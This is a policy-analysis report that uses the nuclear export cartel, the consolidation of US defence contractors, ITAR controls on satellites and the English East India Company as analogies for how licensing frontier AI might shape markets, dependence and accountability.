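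In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe attributes the spread of nuclear weapons to the same kind of competition. If many suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against each other for a lower price, better equipment and looser conditions. Great powers can stop this by organising the suppliers into a cartel, which is easier when the great powers are not fierce rivals. To test the theory, she identified who had supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, before the Suppliers Group existed, and two from 1975 to 1990. After 1990, North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave them up.

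The timing fits, but three periods are not many to test a theory on, and other things changed in the 1970s too. Gheorghe's "cartel" also differs from the usual kind, which fixes prices or divides up customers. The Suppliers Group limits the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology and sets conditions for selling reactors, but its members still compete for reactor orders. It mainly stops them from winning contracts by offering weaker safeguards. We can't tell from Gheorghe's data whether this raised profits, because she counts exporting countries rather than companies. She does record few new transfers after 1991, which does not suggest a flourishing export business.

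### What American companies expected from India

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for decades this shut it out of most nuclear trade. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear sites to inspection. American business had lobbied hard for the change. In a letter to Congress quoted by Rediff (2008), the US Chamber of Commerce said that India might add 30 to 60 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030, for $150 billion of investment, and that even a "modest share" of this could support 250,000 American jobs.

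The $150 billion was a forecast for the whole Indian market. The US-India Business Council had extrapolated it from India's expansion plans, according to Knowledge at Wharton. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists relayed a report that India was ready to buy $150 billion worth of American reactors, equipment and materials, as if all the sales would go to the United States.

India set aside two sites for American companies in July 2009. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that thirteen months later, India's parliament passed a liability law that upset the companies. The law let the operator of a nuclear plant recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused an accident. Many Indians remembered the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, which came from a plant run by an American company's subsidiary and killed thousands of people. South Asian Voices notes that most countries protect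 nuclear suppliers from such claims, and that American companies hesitated even after the Indian government offered subsidised insurance.

Westinghouse agreed in June 2016 to build six reactors in India, with a contract due a year later, Scroll.in reported. The company went bankrupt before the deadline. Meanwhile, Rosatom began building four more reactors at its site in southern India. A state-owned company can accept a risk that would frighten private shareholders, but state ownership did not guarantee a contract. France's state-owned EDF negotiated for more than a decade to sell India six reactors without getting a final contract.

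In December 2025 India replaced its nuclear liability law with the SHANTI Act, which also lets private companies own nuclear plants but keeps enrichment and reprocessing in state hands (Sahdev and Das, 2026, *India opened the reactor, not the fuel*). The new act dropped the clause that suppliers had objected to. Draft rules from August 2026 would make the plant operator strictly liable for accidents (Open Magazine, 2026, *Who Pays If a Nuclear Accident Happens?*) and require it to hold insurance or other financial security (Jacob, 2026, *SHANTI Act draft rules set operator liability, financial safeguards*). The American nuclear industry was still preparing its comments that month (The New Indian Express, 2026, *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India*). India then had about 8.8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity.

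The exemption therefore opened a market in which American companies won almost nothing for 18 years. They stayed away until India, which needs investors for its planned expansion, changed its law and gave them most of the liability rule they wanted.

### Westinghouse's decline and Rosatom's rise

Strict American export rules sometimes sent business to foreign competitors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 barred most nuclear exports to countries that kept any of their nuclear sites closed to inspectors, even where the United States had already promised supplies. The act stopped American fuel deliveries to two reactors that General Electric had built at Tarapur in India, and France took over as supplier in 1982. The number of reactor sales American companies lost because of the act is much harder to establish, because demand was already weakening when it passed and the Three Mile Island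 accident in Pennsylvania followed a year later.

Westinghouse, then owned by Toshiba of Japan, went bankrupt in March 2017 after badly underestimating the cost of four reactors it had promised to build in Georgia and South Carolina. Exports had little to do with it. Buyers still wanted the company because its fuel and maintenance business stayed profitable. This supports the idea that long service contracts are valuable, but it also shows that a famous name and a powerful home country did not protect Westinghouse from its construction costs.

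Rosatom became the leading exporter under the same international guidelines. By the mid-2020s it was building about 20 reactors abroad, far more than anyone else, and held more than two-fifths of the world's enrichment capacity. It offers reactors, fuel, training and credit as a package. Russia agreed to lend Egypt $25 billion for a four-reactor plant, and in Turkey Rosatom took on ownership of the plant. Few private companies could match such terms. Rosatom's success would be hard to explain if the Suppliers Group had simply been a device to enrich American companies. But Rosatom is clearly a national champion, so its success does support the narrower claim that restricted markets favour companies with a state behind them.

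The US government has since moved closer to the Russian approach. In October 2025 it agreed with Westinghouse's current owners, the investment group Brookfield and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco, to arrange financing and help with permits for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors. Once the government has committed the money, it will be entitled to a fifth of the cash that Westinghouse pays out above a set amount. In June 2026 the administration announced $17.5 billion in financing for ten large reactors and the American supply chain, according to IANS's *Trump administration backs USD 17.5 billion plan for nuclear revival* (2026).

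This arrangement gives taxpayers part of the gain from public support, which the free permits of the AI Diffusion Rule did not. It also creates the same conflict of interest as the tariff on Nvidia's chips. Business Standard's *Power minister discusses nuclear roadmap, AI power infrastructure with US* (2026) reports that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, discussed nuclear power with India's power minister in Houston in September 2026. Officials in such talks decide how strict the conditions for American technology should be, and their government may soon earn money when Westinghouse makes a sale.

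### What carries over to AI

A customer that rents a frontier model depends on continued permission to use it, as a reactor owner depends on fuel, but a cutoff affects the customer sooner. A power company can store fuel, and a loaded reactor usually runs for a year or more. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours of the order in June 2026.

The suspicion between nuclear exporters would also carry over to AI. If Washington asked a European developer to stop training a large model, the developer's government would wonder whether OpenAI stood to gain, and even an honest safety argument might not persuade it. States could also copy the nuclear liability rules, so that a hospital using a model, rather than its developer, would be liable for any harm. Nuclear law gives victims an insured defendant and spares them from proving fault. An AI version that kept only the supplier's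 protection would be much worse for the public.

Control over AI has a weaker physical basis than control over nuclear technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear regime an export cartel that works because its members control materials nobody else can get. AI has no real equivalent. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have got large numbers of them into China. The article adds that even one crude bomb changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. A weaker model is therefore still useful, which limits what a licensed company can charge.

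Other differences suggest larger profits in AI. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and competes with coal, gas and solar power, so no reactor maker could charge much more than the alternatives cost. Frontier AI has uses in almost every industry. If a regime also suppressed open-weight models, the modest gains of the nuclear companies would be a poor guide to what AI companies could earn.

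Dependent states would also have less to bargain with. Countries such as West Germany could have built nuclear weapons, and the promise of civilian technology and exports helped persuade them not to. Very few dependent states could credibly threaten to build frontier AI, so the producer states have little reason to offer them an equivalent of Article IV of the Nonproliferation Treaty in return for not building it.

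## Did mergers and export controls favour the largest defence contractors?

Unlike nuclear exporters, which competed for foreign customers, American weapons makers sell mainly to their own government. The government encouraged the largest of them to merge in the 1990s and has long controlled what they may sell abroad. The mergers reduced competition for military contracts, although economists have found no clear rise in what the government paid. The export rules hurt small suppliers most, but the large satellite makers probably lost foreign business too.

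### The dinner of 1993

A prime contractor signs its contract directly with the government and is responsible for the whole weapon or service. It buys engines, electronics and other parts from subcontractors, which have suppliers of their own. Lockheed Martin, for example, is the prime contractor for the F-35 fighter.

After the Cold War, the Pentagon had more contractors than it had work for. In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest companies to a dinner that the industry later called the Last Supper. They warned that spending would fall much further and urged the companies to merge faster, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998). A 1993 Pentagon study had concluded that the country needed two fighter makers instead of five and one bomber maker instead of three. Perry said officials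 would stand by while companies went out of business.

The Pentagon helped to pay for mergers between defence contractors. It had traditionally refused to cover the cost of combining two contractors because the companies had chosen to combine. In July 1993, after several major contractors approached it, the Pentagon changed this policy so that merged companies could charge the government for closing plants, moving equipment and laying off staff. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that the change was meant to encourage mergers.

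GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998) covers seven mergers of defence contractors. By August 1997 the Pentagon had paid $294 million towards their costs and estimated that it had saved $2.2 billion. GAO doubted that the mergers had produced all of these savings. For example, the Pentagon had accepted $489 million of projected savings from better business practices at one Lockheed Martin location, but company officials acknowledged that they could have made some of these improvements without merging.

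Budget cuts would have forced some companies out in any case, and contractors had been buying one another since 1986. Norman Augustine, who had run Lockheed Martin, said the real choice was between ten weak competitors and two strong ones. The government also set a limit on mergers in 1998, when it opposed Lockheed Martin's plan to merge with Northrop Grumman and the companies abandoned it.

### How 51 companies became five

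The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) gives the best-known figure for the mergers. It reports that since the 1990s the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors has fallen from 51 to five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

The department took this from the Commission on the Future of the United States Aerospace Industry's *Final Report* of 2002, which mentions "more than 50" companies and prints a family tree of the mergers. There were never 51 prime contractors all bidding for the same work. The tree starts in 1980 and has more than 70 entries, many of them divisions of larger companies. General Dynamics is one of the five remaining companies, but the missile and space businesses it sold are listed separately, as predecessors of its competitors. Air & Space Forces Magazine had also counted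 51 companies merging into five, but its five included Litton instead of General Dynamics, and its 51 included major subcontractors.

Counts for particular weapons are more useful. The Department of Defense found that the number of companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 in 1990 to three in 1998, while the number making fixed-wing aircraft fell from eight to three. Both numbers were still three in 2020. The number building surface warships fell from eight to two between 1990 and 2020. The decline in aircraft makers began long before the dinner, since a RAND Corporation study (Birkler 2003) counted 11 prime contractors for military aircraft in 1960.

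### Less competition, but no clear rise in prices

The most careful study of the mergers, *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020), used records of 4.3 million contract actions, meaning new contracts and changes to old ones, from 1985 to 2001. The five largest contractors' share of spending in these records rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000. The increase is large, but much less dramatic than a fall from 51 companies to five.

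Carril and Duggan divided the spending into 97 markets and studied four large mergers between 1994 and 1997. Each merger affected some markets far more than others, and they relied on these differences. Simply comparing concentrated markets with others would have misled them, because a company may dominate a market by having the best product.

They measured concentration by adding up the squares of each company's market share, so a monopoly scores 1. When companies with shares a and b merge, the score rises by 2ab. Before their merger, Lockheed had 21.6 percent of the market for guided missiles and Martin Marietta had 4.9 percent, so the merger alone would raise the score by 0.021. In the "weapons" category, Martin Marietta had 20.7 percent but Lockheed had almost nothing, so the merger should have made hardly any difference to the score. If mergers changed how the Pentagon bought things,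 the change should be larger for guided missiles than for weapons.

The changes followed this pattern across the 97 markets. The results imply that when two companies that each hold 10 percent of a market merge, the share of money awarded without competition or after a single bid rises by about 7 percentage points (the average was 42 percent). The share spent through cost-plus contracts rises by about 5 points, from an average of 15 percent. Under these contracts the government reimburses a company's costs and adds a fee, so taxpayers bear most of the risk of an overrun. As a check, Carril and Duggan looked at the markets that the abandoned merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman would have affected most and found no such changes.

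Prices were harder to study, because the records do not show how many items each contract bought. Total spending fell in the markets that the mergers affected most, relative to the others. This is evidence against a large price rise, but the Pentagon may have bought less. Carril and Duggan also compared 194 major weapons programmes. After a merger, costs at the merged companies were 1 or 2 percent higher than expected without one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

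They think the government's power as a buyer is the most likely explanation. The Pentagon is often the only customer, and a company that overcharges for one aircraft may lose the contract for the next. But they could not measure quality, so they would have missed a contractor that kept its price steady but tested its product less. They found slightly fewer cancelled contracts in concentrated markets, whereas *What does consolidation mean for performance?*, another analysis of American defence contracts, links concentration to more cancellations.

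The mergers did not make shareholders rich at first. The Commission on the Future of the United States Aerospace Industry reported that investors in aerospace earned less between 1997 and 2002 than they would have earned on safe government debt. The commission was asking for policies to make the industry more profitable, so it had a reason to stress this. Still, the companies' clearest gain from merging was less competition and less risk, and how much extra profit they made is uncertain.

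### How the Pentagon became dependent

The Pentagon awards about half of its contract money competitively, but for major weapons and equipment the share is usually 15 to 40 percent. Competition mostly happens at the start of a programme. New programmes are rare, and a company that loses may not be able to keep its designers and factories until the next one. If the loser leaves the market, the winner has no rival for later orders. The winner may also own the technical data that another company would need to make spare parts or upgrades.

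War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that when one prime contractor controls a whole programme, the government inevitably has to buy from that contractor and has little power to negotiate. This seems to conflict with Carril and Duggan's findings on price. Both can be true if the Pentagon can resist higher prices but cannot easily get more or better weapons from another supplier.

Officials underestimated this problem in the 1990s. Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in 1998 that a future war would probably end before factories could build more ships or aircraft, though he wanted some spare capacity for munitions. By 2022 three companies made 90 percent of American missiles, and the war in Ukraine was using them faster than factories could replace them. A new competitor could not quickly fill the gap. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition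 for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake* lists obstacles including very high compliance costs, the expertise needed to deal with the contracting bureaucracy and, for submarines, a shipyard that costs billions of dollars.

### SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril

Some new companies have broken into this market. In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force for the right to compete with United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin that had a monopoly on launching the most important military satellites. The next year the Air Force approved SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket for these launches. In April 2025 the Space Force gave SpaceX 28 of the 54 launches it expected to order over five years.

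Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, sued the Army in 2016 for planning to develop a new system without properly considering products already on sale, and won. Anduril, founded in 2017, beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in 2024 for one of two contracts to develop drones that fly alongside fighter aircraft.

These companies show that entry is possible, but few others could have done the same. Two of them had to go to court. All three had money from Founders Fund, billionaire Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, and SpaceX could support itself with commercial launches and NASA contracts while it waited for military ones. Successful entry can also create a new dependence, since the government now relies on SpaceX for much of its access to space.

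The Trump administration has tried to make more room for newcomers. An April 2025 executive order directed the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and to consider cancelling major programmes more than 15 percent late or over budget. A January 2026 order directed officials to identify poorly performing contractors that were buying back their own shares, and to restrict such buybacks in future contracts.

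But the administration has also tied itself more closely to established companies. Boeing won the contract for the next Air Force fighter, the F-47, in March 2025. In January 2026 the Pentagon said it would invest $1 billion in the missile-engine business of L3Harris, a large contractor. Much of that business used to be Aerojet Rocketdyne, which Lockheed Martin, the largest contractor, had tried to buy until the Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal in 2022. The Pentagon's investment may well speed up production, but it gives the Pentagon a financial interest in a company that competes for its contracts.

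### What arms-export rules cost small suppliers

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover items on an official list of military products. A company that makes a listed item must register with the State Department every year, even if it never exports. The lowest annual fee has been $3,000 since January 2025. The company also needs permission before shipping the item abroad or sharing technical information about it with foreigners.

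The staff and lawyers who handle these applications cost far more than registration does. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) reported a survey of 202 space companies and business units. Compliance cost the industry an average of $49 million a year, and the burden was significantly higher for subcontractors and parts suppliers than for prime contractors. A 2008 white paper by the Space Foundation, a space industry advocacy group, called compliance a barrier to entry because small firms lacked the resources for it.

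The companies in the survey attributed $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales to ITAR between 2003 and 2006, about $588 million a year and twelve times what they spent on compliance. The State Department refused fewer than 1 percent of licence applications, so the companies mostly blamed delays. Agreements to share technical help with foreigners took more than three months on average to approve. A prime contractor with steady Pentagon work can wait that long more easily than a supplier that needs a particular foreign order.

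However, companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to report large losses, and the same survey found the industry mostly healthy. Research spending had grown by 8 percent a year since 2003, mainly among subcontractors and suppliers. ITAR made business harder for small firms but did not drive them out in large numbers.

### Did export controls ruin the American satellite industry?

Satellite controls are the usual example of export controls that hurt the country imposing them. The United States had treated commercial satellites as military products for most of the time since 1976, but in 1996 it moved them to the looser rules for civilian goods. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. American companies took part in the investigation, and Congress feared that their advice would help China build better missiles. In 1998 Congress passed a law that returned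 satellites to the military rules, known as ITAR, the following year.

In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite, which supposedly contained no controlled American parts, so that customers could launch it on a Chinese rocket without US government approval. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to more than 20 percent in 2004, according to The Space Review.

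Estimates of the American loss vary widely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) uses manufacturers' revenue, while Mowry's trade-magazine column *Common Ground* (2000) uses new contracts. Flight International quotes the Satellite Industry Association and Issue Number One (2012) quotes the Aerospace Industries Association, both lobby groups. Breaking Defense cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that later published Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020), a rebuttal of the usual story.

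| Source | What it measures | Earlier American share | Later American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| Mowry | Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) |
| Flight International | Communications satellites | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) |
| Issue Number One | Satellite sales | 75% (1995) | 25% (2005) |
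| Breaking Defense | Space commerce | About 70% | Under 30% (2008) |
| Hoffner | Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 69% (2013) |

The most alarming figures are the least reliable. Issue Number One also reports that the rules cost American companies $20.8 billion a year, which cannot be right, because worldwide spending on making satellites was only $11.8 billion in 1998. Breaking Defense puts the total loss from 1999 to 2009 at almost the same sum, $21 billion. Shares of new orders also fluctuate because orders are so few. In 2000 European manufacturers won 16 and American ones 13, so a single order could change the American share by more than three percentage points.

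Hoffner points out that the American share had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. He blames much of the earlier fall on the collapse of telecommunications companies around 2001. He also notes that manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, which means that much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 came from satellites ordered under the earlier ITAR controls.

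His argument disproves the claim that the export rules permanently damaged American companies, but it does not show that the rules did no harm. The companies' share of new orders had already dropped in the first seven months of 2000, soon after the rules changed and before the recession of 2001. The controls probably reduced their business for several years. But William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, was wrong to say that the market share was "permanently lost", as quoted in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

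Investigators found that the most profitable ITAR-free satellite model had always contained controlled American parts, for which suppliers had failed to get licences. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, dropped the ITAR-free line by 2013. In November 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the looser rules but kept the ban on sending them to China.

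### Protected at home, exposed abroad

ITAR restricts what American companies sell abroad but does little to keep foreign weapons out of the United States. Other rules do that, including preferences for American products and security requirements for foreign-owned contractors. AI restrictions could combine both kinds of rule by banning Chinese models at home and requiring permission for sales abroad. The licensed companies would face less competition in the American market but could lose foreign customers to more dependable suppliers.

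A licensed AI company might be able to raise domestic prices more easily than a missile maker can, because few of its millions of customers would have the Pentagon's bargaining power.

Foreign AI customers can leave American suppliers faster than satellite customers could. An airline or a bank can move much of its work to an open-weight Chinese model in weeks, while a satellite operator places an order years before launch. The shutdown of June 2026 also gave foreign customers a stronger reason to look elsewhere than slow paperwork gave satellite buyers. But they may come back quickly if American models are clearly better. Some alternatives may also be no more independent than the ITAR-free satellites were, since a European AI service that runs on Nvidia chips still depends on American export policy.

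Foreign sales also matter more to AI companies than they did to American space companies. Exports brought in less than a tenth of the space companies' revenue between 2003 and 2006, so most of them could survive on domestic orders. Anthropic and OpenAI sell worldwide and have committed to enormous computing bills, which would be much harder to pay from American sales alone.

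## What happened when states chartered companies to trade with and rule foreign populations?

Defence contractors sell mainly to their own government, which can at least refuse to buy. The chartered trading companies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries made their money abroad, and the largest came to rule people they traded with. The best-documented case is the English East India Company. Parliament brought it under control only after a famine and the company's near-bankruptcy, and Indians had almost no part in the decision.

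### What a charter granted

A charter was a document in which a monarch or parliament granted privileges to a group of private investors. The main privilege was a monopoly. In 1600 Elizabeth I gave the East India Company all English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, and in 1602 the Dutch parliament gave the Dutch East India Company (VOC) all Dutch trade there. Each monopoly applied only to people from the company's own country, so the English and the Dutch kept competing, often violently.

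Defenders of these monopolies said that merchants needed ships, forts and warehouses before they could sell anything, and that nobody would pay for them if latecomers could share the trade. Adam Smith answered in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the Portuguese had held almost the whole trade for more than a century without an exclusive company. His example is weaker than it looks because the state had taken the investors' place. The Portuguese crown put up 80 percent of the capital for its Asian venture, according to *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), a working paper that compares SpaceX with the chartered companies.

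Charters could also grant powers of government. Marcuzzi and Terzi say the English charter of 1600 gave the company the power to make treaties, rule territory, administer justice and wage war. But Inkstick Media's *The Company and the State* dates the right to raise soldiers and to make or break peace to 1661, when Charles II granted a new charter.

The English government granted the monopoly on trade with India in exchange for loans. In 1698 the existing company offered £700,000 at 4 percent interest, and a group of rivals offered £2 million at 8 percent. The government needed the larger sum and accepted the rivals' offer, as Smith recounts in *Book V*. The two companies competed for a few years and had merged by 1708. The merged company later complained to Parliament that the competition had been miserable because it raised prices in India and lowered them in England. Smith replied that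 a government should want cheap goods and more production.

A monopoly did not guarantee a profit. The South Sea Company had the exclusive right to supply slaves to Spanish America and permission to send one trading ship there a year. One of the ten voyages made a considerable profit, and almost all the others lost money. Adam Smith suspected that the company's own agents had taken much of the money, since some of them made fortunes within a year.

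### From trade to rule in Bengal

In 1757 the company's troops, under Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey and replaced him with a man who depended on the company. They won again at Buxar in 1764. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, signed a treaty that gave the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal. A local prince, the nawab, stayed formally responsible for civil administration. The company could therefore collect taxes without a formal duty to govern, and within a few years it had increased land revenue by about 30 percent.

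Europeans had until then paid for Indian cloth largely in silver, but now the company could buy it with taxes it collected from Indians. By Smith's figures, the new territories brought in about £2 million in 1768 after military and other costs, at least four times the company's trading profit.

In 1767 the British government claimed the conquered lands for the crown and settled for £400,000 a year, about a fifth of that revenue. Shareholders gained less than one might expect. Their annual dividend rose from 6 to 10 percent, or from £192,000 to £320,000. Employees in India took much of the monopoly rent by trading on their own account, which the company could not stop them from doing.

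### The famine of 1769–70

Crops failed in the autumn of 1768 and again in the summer of 1769, and smallpox broke out. By the middle of 1770 people were starving across much of Bengal and Bihar.

Officials at the time guessed that a third of the population, about ten million people, had died, and many historians have repeated the figure. The demographer Tim Dyson finds it barely credible, because nobody had counted the population and many people missing from the villages had moved elsewhere. Rajat Datta, a historian of Bengal's economy, puts the number at about 1.2 million, and the lowest estimates are around a million.

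The company did not cause the drought, and Bengal had suffered food shortages for decades. But as prices rose, the company bought large amounts of rice for its army. In 1770 its council raised taxes by 10 percent to meet its revenue target. Some employees and their Indian agents cornered grain and sold it at famine prices. The company helped pay for free rice in several towns, though in Calcutta and Burdwan this fed only about 3,000 people a day.

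In the company's defence, its Indian deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan, advised it to raise taxes, and some historians think it had little room to lower them. The company probably made a natural disaster deadlier, but nobody can say how many more people died as a result.

### The rescue

By 1772 the company was running out of money. It was behind on customs duties and its payments to the treasury, had borrowed heavily from the Bank of England, and its staff in India had drawn bills for more than £1.2 million that its London office had to pay. In June a banker named Alexander Fordyce, who had speculated in the company's stock, disappeared and left debts of £550,000. Several banks failed, and lenders stopped extending credit. The directors asked Parliament for help.

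Parliament could hardly refuse, because the company's stock was part of the foundation of British public credit and many members owned some. The historian William Dalrymple says in *How the World's Most Powerful Company Was Dismantled* (DT Next) that about 40 percent of the House of Commons owned stock. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, says in *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (ThePrint, 2026) that nearly a quarter held stock or drew company pay.

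In 1773 the state lent the company £1.4 million. To help it sell its unsold tea, Parliament also let it ship directly to America and undercut the merchants there, and in December men in Boston threw a cargo of it into the harbour. Parliament had changed the rules of colonial trade to keep one company solvent, and it badly misjudged the reaction. Dalrymple goes too far when he says Britain lost thirteen colonies because of this law, since Americans had disputed Parliament's right to tax them for years.

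### How Parliament took control

The loan came with the first serious regulation, and each later act left the company with less.

| Act | What Parliament changed | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating Act, 1773 | Named the first governor-general and his council of four, and set up a royal court in Calcutta | Its monopoly, revenue and army |
| Pitt's India Act, 1784 | Put a government board over its political, military and revenue decisions | Its trade and most appointments |
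| Charter Act, 1813 | Opened trade with India to other British merchants | The China trade and the government of India |
| Charter Act, 1833 | Ended the China monopoly and the company's trading | The government of India, on the crown's behalf |
| Government of India Act, 1858 | Transferred India to the crown | A shell, which Parliament dissolved in 1874 |

The company could still defeat a stronger bill. In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed replacing the company's government with outside commissioners. The company argued that it owned the lands it had gained by negotiating with Indian rulers, although the British state had spent heavily on defending them. The House of Lords rejected the bill and the ministry fell. William Pitt's milder act passed the next year with the company's consent.

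The House of Commons impeached Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, for corruption and oppression, and prosecuted him before the House of Lords. The trial opened in February 1788 and ended in April 1795 with an acquittal, and the company then gave him a pension of £4,000 a year. An official had to answer in London for what he did in India, but the trial took seven years and produced no remedy for anyone he had harmed.

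British merchants and manufacturers who wanted to sell to India did much of the campaigning against the East India Company's monopoly before 1813. The final transfer of power to the Crown came only after the rebellion of 1857, when the company had ruled in Bengal for a century.

### Smith on merchants and Burke on trust

Adam Smith thought that a company's interests as a ruler conflicted with its interests as a merchant. A ruler who lives on taxes gains when the people grow richer, and so should want open markets and good prices for what they produce, while a merchant with a monopoly wants to buy Indian goods cheaply and sell European goods at high prices. Smith wrote that a company of merchants are "incapable of considering themselves as sovereigns, even after they have become such".

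Smith's worst example, which he took from others' reports, was the Dutch VOC. It reportedly burned spices in good years to keep up the price in Europe, and paid people to strip clove and nutmeg trees on islands it did not occupy. Smith had also heard that in Bengal a local chief might order a peasant to plough up poppies and plant rice, supposedly to prevent a famine but really to raise the price of the opium the chief had in store.

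Employees had even less reason than shareholders to care about the country. They meant to make a fortune and leave, after which it would not matter to them if an earthquake swallowed India. Smith said he was criticising the system and not the men, and that their critics would probably have behaved no better. On his argument, replacing bad directors with good ones would achieve little.

Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament who later led the prosecution of Hastings, was more willing to let companies govern. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, which supported Fox's bill, he said he had known merchants with the abilities of great statesmen. He would take power from the company only if the abuse affected something important and was serious, habitual and incurable while the company kept its existing form.

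He then argued that it met these conditions. By his count the company governed 281,412 square miles and some thirty million people, over four times the population of Britain. When its defenders appealed to its "chartered rights", Burke replied that Magna Carta restrained power, whereas the company's was "a charter to establish monopoly, and to create power". He argued that nobody has a natural right to rule others or to shut them out of a trade, so anyone with such a privilege holds it in trust for the people under it and must give it up if they betray that trust. When the company objected that it had paid for its privileges, Burke answered that Parliament had sold its authority but not its control.

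The difference between Smith and Burke matters for any licence. Smith's reasoning would have barred a trading company from ever ruling Bengal. Burke's test requires proof of great and repeated harm, and he applied it thirteen years after the famine.

### What standing Indians had

Under Burke's theory, the company held its power in trust for Indians, but only Parliament could enforce that trust. Indians had no vote in parliamentary elections. Voting at the company's own meetings required £500 of its stock, which the act of 1773 raised to £1,000.

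The new court in Calcutta could hear Indians' complaints against the company's British employees, but it also applied English criminal law to Indians. In 1775 Nandakumar, a Bengali official, accused Hastings of taking bribes. Within weeks he was in prison on an old forgery charge, and in August the court had him hanged under an English statute. Historians still dispute whether Hastings was behind the prosecution, but the case probably discouraged other witnesses. In 1781 Parliament barred the court from hearing cases about revenue or the official acts of the governor-general and his council, which were the decisions that affected most Indians.

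The nawab of the Carnatic, a ruler in southern India, sued the company in the Court of Chancery in London over their financial dealings. In 1793 the court dismissed the claim because the two had dealt with each other as independent states. The company thus escaped the lawsuit as a sovereign, though ten years earlier it had claimed to be a private owner when Parliament tried to take over its lands.

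Things improved slightly for Indians before company rule ended. The reformer Rammohan Roy gave written evidence to a parliamentary committee in 1831. Under the act of 1833, no Indian was to be barred from office because of religion, birth or colour, but in practice the British kept the senior posts.

### Was the company a state from the beginning?

Burke said that the East India Company's constitution "began in commerce and ended in empire", and Dalrymple tells much the same story. But the historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the company was a political body long before Plassey, because in the seventeenth century it already ran towns such as Madras and Bombay, with their own courts, taxes and garrisons.

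If Stern is right, much of the danger lay in the powers that the charter conferred, and a modern licence that only permits a company to sell a product is much less dangerous. Commercial success can turn a trader into a ruler if Burke is right. The company's records give some support to both. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) draws on records of 16,740 meetings of managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. The company had public powers early on, and at first described them as a privilege delegated by the crown and Parliament. As it grew through wars, it became less willing to admit that they were delegated.

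*Outsourcing Empire* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) argues that such companies arose because European rulers wanted power overseas but lacked the money and administrators to exercise it themselves. Investors supplied both in exchange for a monopoly. The arrangement failed when war and government began to cost more than trade brought in. States had also become more capable, and people at home increasingly thought that public power should not be in private hands. The VOC was effectively bankrupt when the Dutch state took it over in 1795.

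Marcuzzi and Terzi emphasise rivalry between states. Governments hesitated to restrain their own company for fear of helping a foreign one, and the companies took advantage of this. The VOC worked against a Dutch reconciliation with Portugal, and for decades it resisted a settlement with England over its killing of English merchants at Ambon, in what is now Indonesia. Marcuzzi and Terzi expect the same reluctance over SpaceX, and possibly AI, so they want rules early. But the companies that everyone remembers are the ones that became powerful, and while a charter made such power possible, it did not make it likely. The Royal African Company, which also had a royal monopoly and forts abroad, could not keep out private traders and went bankrupt.

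### How well the comparison fits AI companies

Several writers have applied this history to AI. Mukunda compares the East India Company with OpenAI and Anthropic, noting that world leaders treated AI executives as peers at the 2026 G7 summit and that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one congressional primary in New York. Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI*, draws the same comparison with OpenAI on a Goalhanger podcast. StratNews Global's *Code Not Cannons* reports a warning about an "AI Raj", in which firms gradually take over government functions in information, infrastructure and money.

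The comparison between chartered companies and AI companies fails if taken literally. By 1803 the East India Company had an army of about 200,000, twice the size of Britain's. AI companies have no soldiers, and they don't tax foreigners or run courts. *Digital Sovereigns Big Tech and Nation-State Influence* (2025) argues that technology companies control no territory and depend on states for basic legal and operational support. No AI company has a monopoly either, as Mukunda concedes.

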